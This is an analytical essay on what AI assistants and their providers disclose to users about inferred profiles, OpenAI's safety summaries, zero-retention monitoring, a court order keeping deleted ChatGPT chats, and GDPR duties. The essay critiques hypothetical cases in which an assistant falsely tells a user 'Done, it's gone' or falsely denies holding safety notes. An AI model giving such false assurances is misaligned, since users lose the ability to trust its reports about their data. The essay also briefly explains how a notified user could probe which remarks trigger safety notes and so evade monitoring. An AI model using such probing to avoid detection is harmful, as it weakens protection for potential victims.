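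They built this into a dashboard called TalkTuner, which showed the model's estimates beside the chat and let users change them. Nineteen people tried it. After six exchanges, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over whole conversations, they were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%). One woman got better answers after setting her gender to male, which she could not have discovered from a list of saved memories. Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the model had inferred, but one participant said that if such a picture always existed, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". Most participants were students or researchers, so they may have been more curious about the model than other users.

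Two years on, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, extended this approach from demographic categories to conclusions about people's lives. Their tool draws inferences from a person's exported ChatGPT history and links each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen American users rated 215 inferences about themselves. They had picked half of these because they stood out, and the tool added the ones it scored as most sensitive. The participants were mostly curious, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort depended heavily on whether an intrusive inference was also a surprise:

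| How the participant rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

In 22 cases, participants were uncomfortable with an inference they considered wrong. For example, the tool had treated one person's single request as a lasting habit. In another 15 cases, the inference was right, but the participant did not want it revealed. One inference connected a participant's legal records with gender identity, and the participant called it "a little bit of a violation" in the current political climate.

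Participants also cared who would use the inferences. Average comfort was 3.75 when ChatGPT's provider would use them to improve conversations, but 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. A notice that names an inference but not its recipients would leave out information that mattered to participants.

The tool's inferences approximate those a company's software might make, but are not ChatGPT's actual profiles. The participants had also agreed to look at them in a session set aside for that purpose. Someone who comes across the same inference while planning a trip might be less curious and more upset than they were.

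### Does a guess call for more disclosure than a stated fact?

Ruth knew she was mentioning three migraines, but she has no comparable way of knowing that her profile says "chronic migraine". She didn't choose to reveal that label, she can't correct it until she learns of it, and it may be false. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated 34 of the 215 inferences (16%) as inaccurate. Both *p* and the harm from silence therefore tend to be higher for inferred attributes than for facts the user stated.

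Still, disclosing every inference would be excessive, since hardly anyone needs to hear about one like "User likes Nirvana." Users can also be shocked by facts they stated themselves. One of Monteiro and colleagues' participants was upset by an inference about her perseverance in a difficult period, partly because it made her realize how much she had told OpenAI. A rule that covered only inferences would let an assistant bring up a year-old confession in a new setting without explanation. An inference deserves extra disclosure when it is sensitive or could affect something important, and old confidences sometimes deserve it too.

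The hardest objection to answer is that announcing a guess can do harm. Suppose an assistant concludes from a teenager's questions that he is gay, and tells him so. A parent may be reading over his shoulder. He may not be ready to hear the guess if it is right, and it may hurt him even if it is wrong. One of TalkTuner's testers described how a man whose friends mock him as feminine might feel if a chatbot did the same. The announcement also puts the guess into the chat history in plain words, where anyone with access to the account can find it.

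The test for when to speak compares only silence and speaking, but the system can also discard a guess, because it made the guess itself. Let *b* be the average time that using the guess saves the user, *e* the chance that the guess is wrong, and *h* the time she loses to an undiscovered error. Using the guess silently is then worth *b* − *p* × *e* × *h*. If she corrects any error as soon as she hears of it, using the guess and telling her is worth *b* − *c*, where *c* is again the time she loses when the system speaks. Discarding the guess is worth zero.

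In this table *e* is 16%, as in the study, and *p* is 95%. The other numbers, in minutes, are invented. An undiscovered error wastes one minute for the music and an hour for the other guesses.

| Guess | *b* | *c* | Use silently | Use and tell | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes Nirvana | 0.2 | 0.25 | **0.05** | −0.05 | 0 |
| Chronic migraine, with Ruth alone | 5 | 0.25 | −4.1 | **4.75** | 0 |
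| A teenager's sexuality | 5 | 30 | −4.1 | −25 | **0** |

Minutes are a poor measure of how badly a teenager could be harmed if his family found out. For such subjects, a fixed rule is safer than an estimate. If telling the user about a guess would do harm, the assistant should not store the guess or rely on it. This rule keeps the duty to disclose without forcing an announcement on anyone. It also removes the temptation to hide a guess because it is awkward.

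An assistant can often get what it needs by asking instead of guessing. It could ask Ruth whether she prefers to travel later in the day and save her answer, instead of storing "chronic migraine". She would then have stated the fact herself, and the note would contain nothing about her health. If she asks the reason for the question, the assistant should give her the real one.

If the software keeps sensitive inferences, it can let the user choose when to look at them. It could show a short notice that the assistant has drawn new conclusions about her, which she can review in private before it uses them. Monteiro and colleagues similarly recommend that users see each new inference beside the messages it came from, and accept or reject it before it influences later chats. They acknowledge that frequent reviews would be a burden. At the rate in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an average participant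 would have had about seven saved memories to review, which is manageable, but a profile that software rewrites every few days could produce many more.

The rule against storing what the assistant could not disclose is hardest to apply when storing a guess would protect the user. If an assistant infers that a user may have an eating disorder, it can avoid suggesting calorie targets for the rest of the conversation without storing anything. In a new chat the next day, it would no longer have that inference and might recommend a strict diet. A lasting note would prevent this, but telling the user about it could drive her away or make her hide her symptoms.

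## Safety notes that the user's memory settings do not control

*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are notes OpenAI keeps about some users at risk. OpenAI has described them only for suicide, self-harm and violence, not for eating disorders. They are separate from ChatGPT's memory feature, and turning memory off doesn't turn them off.

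### From one conversation to the next

An earlier message can show that a harmless-looking request is dangerous. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT on Monday that he sees no reason to go on living. On Thursday he opens a new chat and asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous. A careful parent could ask the same question, so a model given only Thursday's message may answer it. If the model also has Monday's message, it can leave out the number, ask how he is and suggest someone to call.

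*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that OpenAI had already worked with more than 170 mental health experts to make ChatGPT better at recognizing distress. Safety summaries carry warning signs over to later chats as short, factual notes about what the user said, written by a model trained for safety reasoning. ChatGPT uses a note only if it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and may then try to calm the conversation, refuse to give harmful details or suggest a safer alternative. OpenAI says the notes are not for personalization, so a remark recorded in one shouldn't affect which films ChatGPT recommends.

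OpenAI has not published the exact criteria for writing a note. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to include and how long the model should consider the note. OpenAI says it keeps the notes for "a limited time", which could mean a week or a year.

It may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. These notes would then matter to far more people, because microbiologists and security testers ask alarming questions as part of their work.

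### What stays on when memory is off

OpenAI tells users about this exception on its memory help page and in *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Both pages mention only limited uses of "context", without explaining that this context may be a note a model wrote about the user.

The exception matters most for temporary chats, which stay out of the user's history. OpenAI says in *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* that the "Unpersonalized" option "does not use memory, custom instructions, or plugins". Further down the page, it says ChatGPT may still use information from earlier conversations for safety, and links to the May announcement. Someone who reads only the option's description could reasonably expect ChatGPT to use nothing from earlier conversations.

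The announcement and help pages leave several practical questions open:

| Question about a safety summary | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Can the user see it? | No stated way to see it |
| Can the user correct or delete it? | No control for it among the memory settings |
| Does deleting the original chat delete it? | Not stated |
| Does ChatGPT mention it when asked? | Not stated |
| Does a data export include it? | Not stated; exports contain chats and "other relevant account data" |
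| Can OpenAI's staff read it? | Not stated |

The wording about exports comes from OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. Users may also have a legal right to see, correct or delete their data, depending on where they live. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) provides a portal for such requests. It also lets OpenAI keep some data for safety reasons after the user deletes it. OpenAI revised the policy four days after announcing the summaries.

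In the same policy, OpenAI tells Americans that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". A note that a user wrote "I want to die" on 3 May would record a statement, while "User is suicidal" would be an inferred characteristic. OpenAI calls its summaries factual, which suggests that they record statements, but it has not published a real summary.

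OpenAI invites users to ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them. ChatGPT uses a safety note only when there is a serious concern, so it probably doesn't have one in its context during an ordinary chat. If Ruth asked while planning a trip and ChatGPT replied, "OpenAI has no safety notes about you," that could be an honest mistake. The reply would be a false denial if ChatGPT gave it in a high-risk conversation, with the note in its context.

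The October 2026 Model Spec's rules on context appear to forbid the sentence in both cases. However, OpenAI has not said whether safety summaries count as privileged information, which its models must protect.

### What the evaluations measured

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations that imitated high-risk situations and measured how often it gave the intended safe response. It reported these improvements:

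| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

Only the second row concerns safety summaries, because a model can already read the earlier part of the current conversation without one. Even in that row, some of the improvement may come from training the model to use such context more carefully.

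OpenAI gives no starting or final rates. If the 52% is a relative improvement, safe responses could have risen from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. A rate can't exceed 100%, so the starting rate was at most 66%, and ChatGPT previously failed at least a third of these tests. If OpenAI means percentage points, the starting rate was at most 48%. The change is large in either case, but readers can't tell from these figures how often the current system fails.

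OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI has not published the spread of scores, so the accuracy average could mean that most summaries had small flaws or, if the lowest possible score was 1, that about five in six were perfect and the rest were entirely wrong. These problems would need different remedies. OpenAI also has not said who assigned the scores.

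A larger omission is the rate of false alarms. High-risk situations are rare, so even an accurate system can write many notes about people who are in no danger. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are at serious risk and the system writes notes about 900 of them. If it also writes a note about one in a thousand of the other users, that adds 999 notes, and more than half of the notes are about people who are not at serious risk. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's published figures are consistent with such a result.

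OpenAI checked whether the summaries made ordinary conversations worse and found no meaningful difference in which responses users preferred. That is reassuring for requests about recipes and emails, but it is weaker evidence about how ChatGPT would treat a nurse with a mistaken safety note who asks about lethal doses, because her question resembles the cases in which ChatGPT is supposed to become more cautious.

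### How telling someone could defeat the note

OpenAI's announcement does not mention alerting the user when ChatGPT creates a summary, and does not explain why. There are good reasons not to send an alert.

A person in crisis could read "ChatGPT has saved a note about your suicide risk" as a diagnosis, or as a warning that the police are coming. A violent partner who checks the person's phone could also see the notice. The notice might also make the person stop confiding in ChatGPT, which would then have fewer chances to direct them to help.

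The notice could help someone planning violence. A man who means to attack a former colleague might learn which remark triggered the notice, then rephrase it or open another account. After several notices, he could work out what he can say without triggering one.

This risk of evasion is a weaker objection when the user is a danger only to himself, because the note exists for his benefit. When the note protects other people, the objection is strongest, and *c*, the downside of speaking in the earlier test for when to speak, must also include the danger to possible victims, which can easily outweigh everything else.

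All these arguments are about telling a particular person about a particular note, so they give OpenAI no reason to hide the general practice of keeping safety summaries. It has already announced that practice publicly, including to people who might want to evade it. OpenAI has published no test of how people react to a notice. Clinicians could help it compare different wordings, and the objections about distress and candour might depend heavily on tone.

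### What silence costs

Suppose Ruth tells ChatGPT that her brother has talked about killing himself, and asks how to support him. The summary should record that she is worried about her brother, but it reads "user discussed suicide plans". Two weeks later, in an unpersonalized temporary chat, she asks how many of her migraine tablets she can safely take in a day. ChatGPT gives her a crisis line number and declines to discuss doses.

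Ruth can't correct a note she doesn't know about. She may assume that ChatGPT treats everyone this way, or guess the dose. An incorrect saved memory about her would at least appear in a list. Caution is valuable when the summary is correct, but an incorrect summary can keep ordinary medical information from someone who needs it.

More serious consequences can follow when OpenAI's automated systems flag an account. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff review the conversation and may ban the user. OpenAI tells the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to others, and may alert a teenager's parents if their accounts are linked. It acknowledges that automated systems can miss "intent or nuance". It also has not said whether a safety summary can trigger or influence such a review.

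A safety note is milder than the loss of an account, but it gives Ruth less chance to correct a mistake. She sees only a cautious answer, so unlike a user who loses his account, she doesn't know that anything has happened and has nothing to appeal.

A second group of users has a complaint even if every note is accurate. A man might turn memory off precisely because he wants to talk about his suicidal thoughts without leaving a record. The possibility of a safety summary matters to him, since he might not have spoken had he known about it. OpenAI has disclosed it on its help pages, so it has not lied to him. But someone who turns memory off can easily believe that nothing will be kept, and that belief is false in exactly the situation he cares about. If he types "good, now you won't remember this", the model should correct him.

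The argument for silence that is hardest to answer is that his mistake may save his life, because it leads him to talk. But a safety system that depends on people misunderstanding a privacy setting will stop working as they find out, and they could then also distrust the crisis line that ChatGPT recommends.

### Notice before, during and after

The simplest improvement is to tell everyone in advance. A line beside the memory switch and the "Unpersonalized" option could read: "In rare, high-risk situations, ChatGPT may still use short safety notes from earlier chats." This would reveal nothing about any individual, so it can't expose a person in crisis or help a violent person identify the remark that prompted a note. OpenAI already gives general notice of a more intrusive measure by telling families in its privacy policy that parents may receive safety alerts if they link their accounts.

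A general notice would correct the misunderstanding among people who turn memory off. It wouldn't help Ruth with the note about her brother, because she would have no reason to think the notice applied to her.

The model could help Ruth without announcing that it has a note. Before refusing to discuss doses, it could write, "In an earlier chat you talked about suicide. Were you thinking about yourself?" She could explain that she had meant her brother. Someone who really was at risk would get a question about how he is, which is easier to hear than being told about a note. The model should ask only when the note is about to change an answer, and should word the question more vaguely if someone else may be reading.

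Questions about safety notes are harder to answer truthfully when the notes concern harm to others, because refusing to answer only when a note exists would reveal it. ChatGPT could give every user the same answer: "OpenAI sometimes keeps safety notes about threats to other people. I never confirm or deny whether one exists." For notes about the user's own safety, it could describe whatever it can see. No user would receive a false denial, and a potential attacker would learn only what OpenAI has already published.

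OpenAI could also tell users what a summary contained once it expires. Users know the facts best, so the errors they report would help OpenAI measure how accurate its summaries are. But the notice would come too late for Ruth's question about tablets, and it could unexpectedly remind someone of the worst week of his life. A page of expired self-harm notes that users can open when they choose would be kinder than a message. Notes about possible violence might need to stay off the page, since old ones could still reveal how to avoid detection. Staff could check a sample of those notes instead.

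### Limiting who can read the record

A user may object less to a safety record if hardly anyone can read it. OpenAI has developed a system for this, Private Safety Processing, and previewed it on 19 August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system is for businesses that connect their own software to OpenAI's models. Some of these businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI does not keep prompts or responses after processing them.

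Under such an agreement, OpenAI's automated checks had examined each exchange separately and could miss a pattern across exchanges. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another.

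The new system lets software look across conversations while keeping their content from OpenAI's staff. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by an AI consultancy, describes how it stores the records:

1. An automated check flags an exchange, or the system selects it as part of a sample.
2. The system encrypts the exchange and places it in the customer's own storage for 30 days. The customer must not set it to delete earlier.
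3. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record, but no copy.

If automated checks find a risk, OpenAI's staff see the alert's type and severity, while the customer receives the full alert. The customer can investigate, appeal and decide whether to show OpenAI the content. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report them.

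OpenAI also reserves the right to suspend zero retention for a particular customer when necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read flagged content, but it notifies the customer in writing beforehand. Anthropic went further and required 30 days of retention from all business customers who use its most capable models. It expected this to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. Both companies evidently think monitoring can still work when the customer knows about it. But a company with a contract is easier to hold to account than an anonymous user, so these policies are better evidence for giving users general notice than for announcing individual notes.

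Axios reports that Private Safety Processing does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. It protects the business customer, who may not be the person typing. If Ruth's employer built a staff assistant with Private Safety Processing and one of her messages raised an alert, her employer could read the message but OpenAI's employees could not. Ruth might well have preferred that OpenAI's employees read it instead of her employer.

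*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk abstract by Tetali, lists appeals among the unsolved problems of such designs. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure. Appeals are difficult because a reviewer who can't read a conversation can't tell whether the alert was mistaken, and the customer has to give up some privacy to prove that it was. OpenAI has since started a pilot of a related system, also for businesses, that keeps prompts and responses encrypted during processing, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026).

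A consumer version could work well for notes about self-harm. ChatGPT's software would use the summary to answer more carefully, and OpenAI's staff could not open it. It would suit notes about violence less well, since someone has to read the conversation before deciding whether to call the police. It is also unclear who would hold the key. The customer holds it in the business version, but a user who held the key to her own safety summary could read it.

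## Deleted chats kept under a court order

In 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. The order came in a lawsuit that The New York Times had brought over OpenAI's use of its articles. For four and a half months, OpenAI could not erase deleted chats within 30 days, as it usually promised.

### What deleting normally does

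ChatGPT deletes data from several places at different speeds. The 30-day deletion promise covers only the chat itself, with exceptions for legal and security reasons.

Deleting a chat does not delete memories saved from it. If ChatGPT had saved the note "Ruth gets migraines", the note would remain until Ruth deleted it in settings or asked ChatGPT to forget it. OpenAI may then keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days for safety and debugging. If she turns off the setting that lets ChatGPT refer to her chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT has learned from that history for deletion within 30 days.

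### Why a judge wanted the deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations later joined the case. They wanted ChatGPT's conversation logs as evidence that it reproduced their articles. In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users had asked to delete.

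By May the judge still had no satisfactory answer. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

OpenAI (2025) objected the next day in a letter to the court, arguing that the order forced it to disregard commitments to hundreds of millions of people and that the deleted conversations would add little to the tens of billions it already kept. On 16 May Wang refused to change the order. She repeated a hypothetical she had raised in January, in which someone uses ChatGPT to get around the Times's paywall, hears about the lawsuit and has his chats deleted. If people like him delete more of their chats than others do, the surviving chats will understate the copying.

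A hypothetical example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose users have 900 chats and delete 300 of them. Copied articles appear in 1% of the 600 surviving chats (6 chats) and 4% of the deleted ones (12 chats). The true rate is 18 in 900, or 2%, but an estimate based on the surviving chats would be 1%. The newspapers had not shown that deleted chats differed in this way, and could hardly do so without seeing any. Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were infringing copyright.

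Almost none of the people whose chats OpenAI was now keeping were involved in the lawsuit. Two users tried to intervene and failed. Belanger (2025) reports in *Judge denies creating "mass surveillance program" harming all ChatGPT users* that Wang rejected the first request because the user had made it on behalf of his company, which should have hired a lawyer to write it.

### How OpenAI told its users

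OpenAI explained the order to users on 5 June, 23 days after Wang issued it. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025) lists the affected plans as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. Enterprise and Edu customers were exempt, as were businesses with a zero data retention agreement. The order did cover temporary chats, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*.

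Until then, someone relying on the 30-day promise could see that it had an exception for legal reasons, but not that the exception already applied.

Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, said that OpenAI stored the chats separately and that only a small legal and security team could open them, solely to meet legal obligations. According to an Ars Technica report, *OpenAI confronts user panic over court-ordered retention of ChatGPT logs*, his questions and answers clearly explained why OpenAI was keeping the data. But one of the questions was whether OpenAI would still retain chats that a user deleted, and he replied that the Times "is demanding that we retain even deleted ChatGPT chats". The answer was yes. His wording left open whether the demand would succeed, although OpenAI had already told the court that it was taking steps to comply.

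He also left out Wang's assurances, given at a hearing on 27 May, that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that she invited OpenAI to point worried customers to those remarks. The notice instead called the lawsuit baseless and the demand an overreach. OpenAI was entitled to argue its case, but doing so in the notice made it harder for users to see what was happening to their chats.

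OpenAI posted the notice on its website, where someone deleting a chat would not come across it. A sentence beside the delete button would have reached those users when they needed it.

### The end of the duty, with exceptions

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, lifted that duty as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to store the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. For example, it had to keep a chat that a user in Chicago deleted in July, but not one that a user in Berlin deleted that month. The agreement sets no date for erasing the stored data.

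OpenAI updated its notice on 22 October, nearly four weeks after the duty ended. Lightcap describes the remaining material as "limited historical April–September 2025 user data". The data probably starts in April because chats that users deleted in mid-April were still awaiting erasure when the order arrived.

According to the update, OpenAI no longer had "to indefinitely retain new user data going forward". That was not quite true, because in the October agreement OpenAI committed to keep preserving the logs of accounts associated with about 90 web domains, wherever the users were. Most of the domains belong to news sites, including that of the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald. A journalist there with a ChatGPT account under a work address could have read the update and wrongly concluded that deletion worked normally again. The statement is a half-truth of the kind the *Restatement* describes,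 and briefly mentioning the exception would have corrected it.

### Millions of chats that nobody had deleted

The newspapers also asked for chat logs. By OpenAI's account, they first wanted 1.4 billion conversations, and later a random sample of 20 million consumer chats from between December 2022 and November 2024. On 12 November, OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) told users about the smaller demand. OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the chats relevant to the newspapers' claims, but the newspapers refused.

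Stein sided with the newspapers on 5 January 2026. Belanger (2026), in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, reports that he did so because OpenAI had removed identifying information, the sample was a tiny part of the whole, and even chats without copied articles could bear on OpenAI's defence of fair use, a rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* states that the company complied, under controls meant to stop the Times copying or printing irrelevant chats.

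Ruth might therefore have worried about the wrong chats. A chat she began and deleted in July 2025 was too recent for the sample, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would not hand over the stored deletions "at this time". But a chat from 2024 she had left in her history could have gone to the newspapers' lawyers and consultants. Removing her name would help, but a message about a late report, warehouse shifts and three migraines might still identify her to someone who knew her.

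In March, Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

On 9 July, the newspapers also asked for sanctions against OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted or compressed billions of conversations, which made them unsearchable (News Plaintiffs, 2026). *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes one of their lawyers accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". OpenAI calls the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*.

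MediaPost's *Publishers ask judge to sanction OpenAI* describes a letter in which the newspapers count logs that users themselves had deleted among those destroyed. An opponent in court may see a deletion as the loss of evidence even when the user sees it as the company keeping its promise. The newspapers had already asked in January whether OpenAI could restore deleted chats, so the dispute could still reach conversations from before the order.

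In July, Wang asked the parties to propose a timetable for arguing the sanctions motion, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (2026). OpenAI's chronology of the case, which runs to 30 October, lists no decision on it. The US government took OpenAI's side on the main question, fair use, in September, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). The parties were still waiting for a ruling on that question at the start of November, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

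### "Delete this and forget it"

Suppose Ruth, an American with a Plus subscription, finished her email in July 2025 and typed "delete this and forget it". She probably wanted the remark about migraines erased everywhere. ChatGPT could delete a saved memory at her request, but it had no control over OpenAI's logs.

If the assistant had told Ruth "Done, it's gone," it would have been wrong even without the court order. The chat would have stayed in her history until she deleted it, and then in OpenAI's systems for up to 30 days. Under the order, it would have been kept indefinitely even after she deleted it. Ruth would also have had no reason to look further, because the assistant appeared to have done what she asked.

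ChatGPT could instead have told her that she could delete chats and manage memory in settings. That answer would have been true and useful, and would have avoided promises about servers the model can't see. But she asked for erasure, and mentioning only the controls would have implied that using them would achieve it. If ChatGPT had known about the order, omitting it would have misled her. Referring her to settings would have been adequate if the settings page had mentioned the order.

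An accurate warning needs only a few sentences: "I've removed the saved note about your migraines. You can remove this chat from your history by deleting it from the sidebar. OpenAI normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but a court order currently requires it to keep them in restricted storage." ChatGPT should include the first sentence only if its software has confirmed the removal.

The warning still affects what Ruth does next, even though she can't take back what she has already written. She might have been about to add the name of her medication, and can now leave it out. If she had pasted a work password into the chat, she would know to change it instead of relying on deletion. The warning would have been more useful for the migraines if it had come before she typed.

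The right answer also depended on the date. The table assumes that Ruth deletes the chat on the day she asks.

| Statement by the assistant | March 2025 | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This chat is gone for good." | False for up to 30 days | False | False for up to 30 days |
| "OpenAI erases deleted chats within 30 days." | True, apart from legal and security exceptions | False | True again, with the same exceptions |
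| "A court order makes OpenAI keep newly deleted chats." | False | True | False for most users |
| "I can't see OpenAI's logs, and legal duties can delay erasure." | True | True | True |

Only the last statement is safe for a model without current information, but it is also the vaguest, and in July it would have left out the most important fact. A model should mention the order if it has information about it, and otherwise give the last statement and direct Ruth to OpenAI's current notice.

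### Promises that go out of date

The preservation order applied to new deletions for 136 days. Throughout that time, a model whose training data stopped in early 2025 could have answered questions about deletion by repeating the 30-day promise, without any information about the order.

A later model can make the opposite mistake. If its training data ended in August 2025, it may keep telling people that OpenAI retains deleted chats indefinitely, even after its duty to do so has ended. Newer training data would not reliably fix this, because the articles from that summer remain online and the data may contain far more text about the alarm than about the October agreement. Someone who believes the outdated warning may not bother to delete a chat that OpenAI would now erase.

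Software could solve much of this by giving the model current facts whenever a user asks about deletion. For Ruth in July 2025, those facts might have included the normal 30-day period, the court order and its starting date, and the date someone at OpenAI last checked the information. The model would also need details of her account, since the order did not apply to Enterprise customers and the later agreement treated Europeans differently. Account details matter even without a court order. Anthropic's retention periods, for instance, depend on whether the user has allowed training.

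Such a source would not prove that a server had erased anything unless the software returned a confirmation once the erasure was complete, up to a month after Ruth's request. The source also couldn't list every legal demand, because courts sometimes forbid a company to reveal one. The model should therefore tell every user, as with safety notes about violence, that it can't say whether a legal demand affects their chats.

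### Should this be the company's job?

There is a good case for having OpenAI, rather than its models, tell users about the order. OpenAI's lawyers knew about the order the day it arrived, and the company knew which plans it covered and could contact its users. A model has access to one conversation at a time and may misstate a legal point. If ChatGPT had wrongly told an Enterprise customer that his deleted chats were being kept under the order, it would have worried him needlessly. Users and courts can also hold the company responsible for the wording of a public notice.

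Some critics would place the duty even earlier, when companies decide what to collect. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, who lectures at the University of Vermont, argues that companies that really cared about privacy "wouldn't be collecting all this data to begin with". The order partly supports his view. It did not affect businesses with zero data retention, because OpenAI had never stored their chats. But a short retention period did not protect chats, because the order applied to data that was about to be erased. ChatGPT also has to store conversations if users want to return to them, so some duty to explain will remain.

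The company, rather than the model, should announce changes, correct its help pages and notify users whose data a new order affects. But Ruth typed "delete this" into the chat, so the model still has to respond, and its reply will affect what she believes. It can avoid promising erasure without knowing the law.

OpenAI is responsible for that reply too, and it could have prevented a false promise in May 2025 without retraining ChatGPT. Its lawyers may have needed time to agree on exactly how to describe the order, but OpenAI could have added an interim instruction not to promise erasure to the system prompt the same day.

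## What the law requires users to be told without asking

A provider that changes how long it keeps deleted chats may have a legal duty to announce the change. Many countries require companies to explain, without being asked, what they do with personal data. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Its duties fall on the "controller", the organization that decides why and how to use the data, which for a consumer assistant is normally the provider. The model has no legal duties, though the provider may be held responsible for the model's answers to users.

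### At the start, from elsewhere and on request

Article 12 of the GDPR requires companies to inform people concisely, in plain language and somewhere easy to find. Articles 13 to 15 specify what information companies must give.

Article 13 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), covers data that a company collects from the person herself. The company must tell her, "at the time when personal data are obtained", who it is, why it wants the data and on what legal basis, who will receive the data, and how long it will keep them or how it will decide that. It must also explain her rights, such as correction and erasure. The Irish Data Protection Commission's guidance, *The right to be informed (transparency) (Article 13 & 14 GDPR)*, adds that a company must tell people before it uses their data for a new purpose, but need not repeat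 what they already know.

Suppose Ruth, who works in Dublin, uses an assistant with memory. Under that exception, one clear explanation when she signs up can cover every note the assistant later writes about her, so Article 13 does not require it to tell her when it saves a note about her migraines.

Article 14 covers data that the company did not obtain from the person. The company must tell the person the categories of data and their source, generally within a month. There are more exceptions than for data collected directly from the person, for instance where informing people would take disproportionate effort.

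Under Article 15, a company must tell a user whether it holds data about her and give her a copy only if she asks. It normally has a month to do so. The 80 people who donated their ChatGPT histories to Dash and colleagues had used this right.

A provider can therefore comply by telling every user that it keeps profiles, and telling Ruth what hers contains only when she asks. This resembles a firm duty to disclose that a profile exists and a looser duty to mention each use of it, but the GDPR has no general rule requiring the assistant to explain why it chose a particular train.

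The GDPR does not prescribe a form for requests for personal data. If a user types "what do you have on me?" into the chat, the provider can't safely assume that the model's reply is enough, because the model has access to only some of the records. The model should also direct the user to the provider's export tool or privacy portal.

### Ruth's records under the GDPR

The table applies these articles to four invented records.

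| Record | What the provider must explain unasked | What it owes on request |
|---|---|---|
| Saved memory: "Ruth gets migraines" | To Ruth: why it saves such notes and for how long | The note |
| Synthesized profile: "Chronic migraine" | To Ruth: that it draws conclusions about users, of what kind and from what | The profile and the data behind it |
| Log of a deleted chat | To Ruth: how long it keeps deleted chats, or how it decides | A copy, while one exists |
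| Saved memory: "Ruth's manager is strict about late reports" | To the manager: what kind of data it holds and where it came from, unless an exception applies | To the manager: the note, with protection for Ruth's privacy |

The profile is the hardest case, because "chronic migraine" came neither from Ruth nor from another person. In *Másdi* (2024), a case about Covid certificates in Hungary, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 14 covers data an authority generates itself, as well as data from an outside source. By that reasoning, a provider should tell users unprompted that it generates conclusions about their health. A general statement would probably be enough, since Article 14 requires disclosure of the categories of data, not the data themselves.

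If Ruth asks, she is entitled to much more. Under guidelines on profiling that European regulators adopted in 2018, a company must give people access to both the profile and the data used to build it. ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details, so it would probably not be a sufficient reply.

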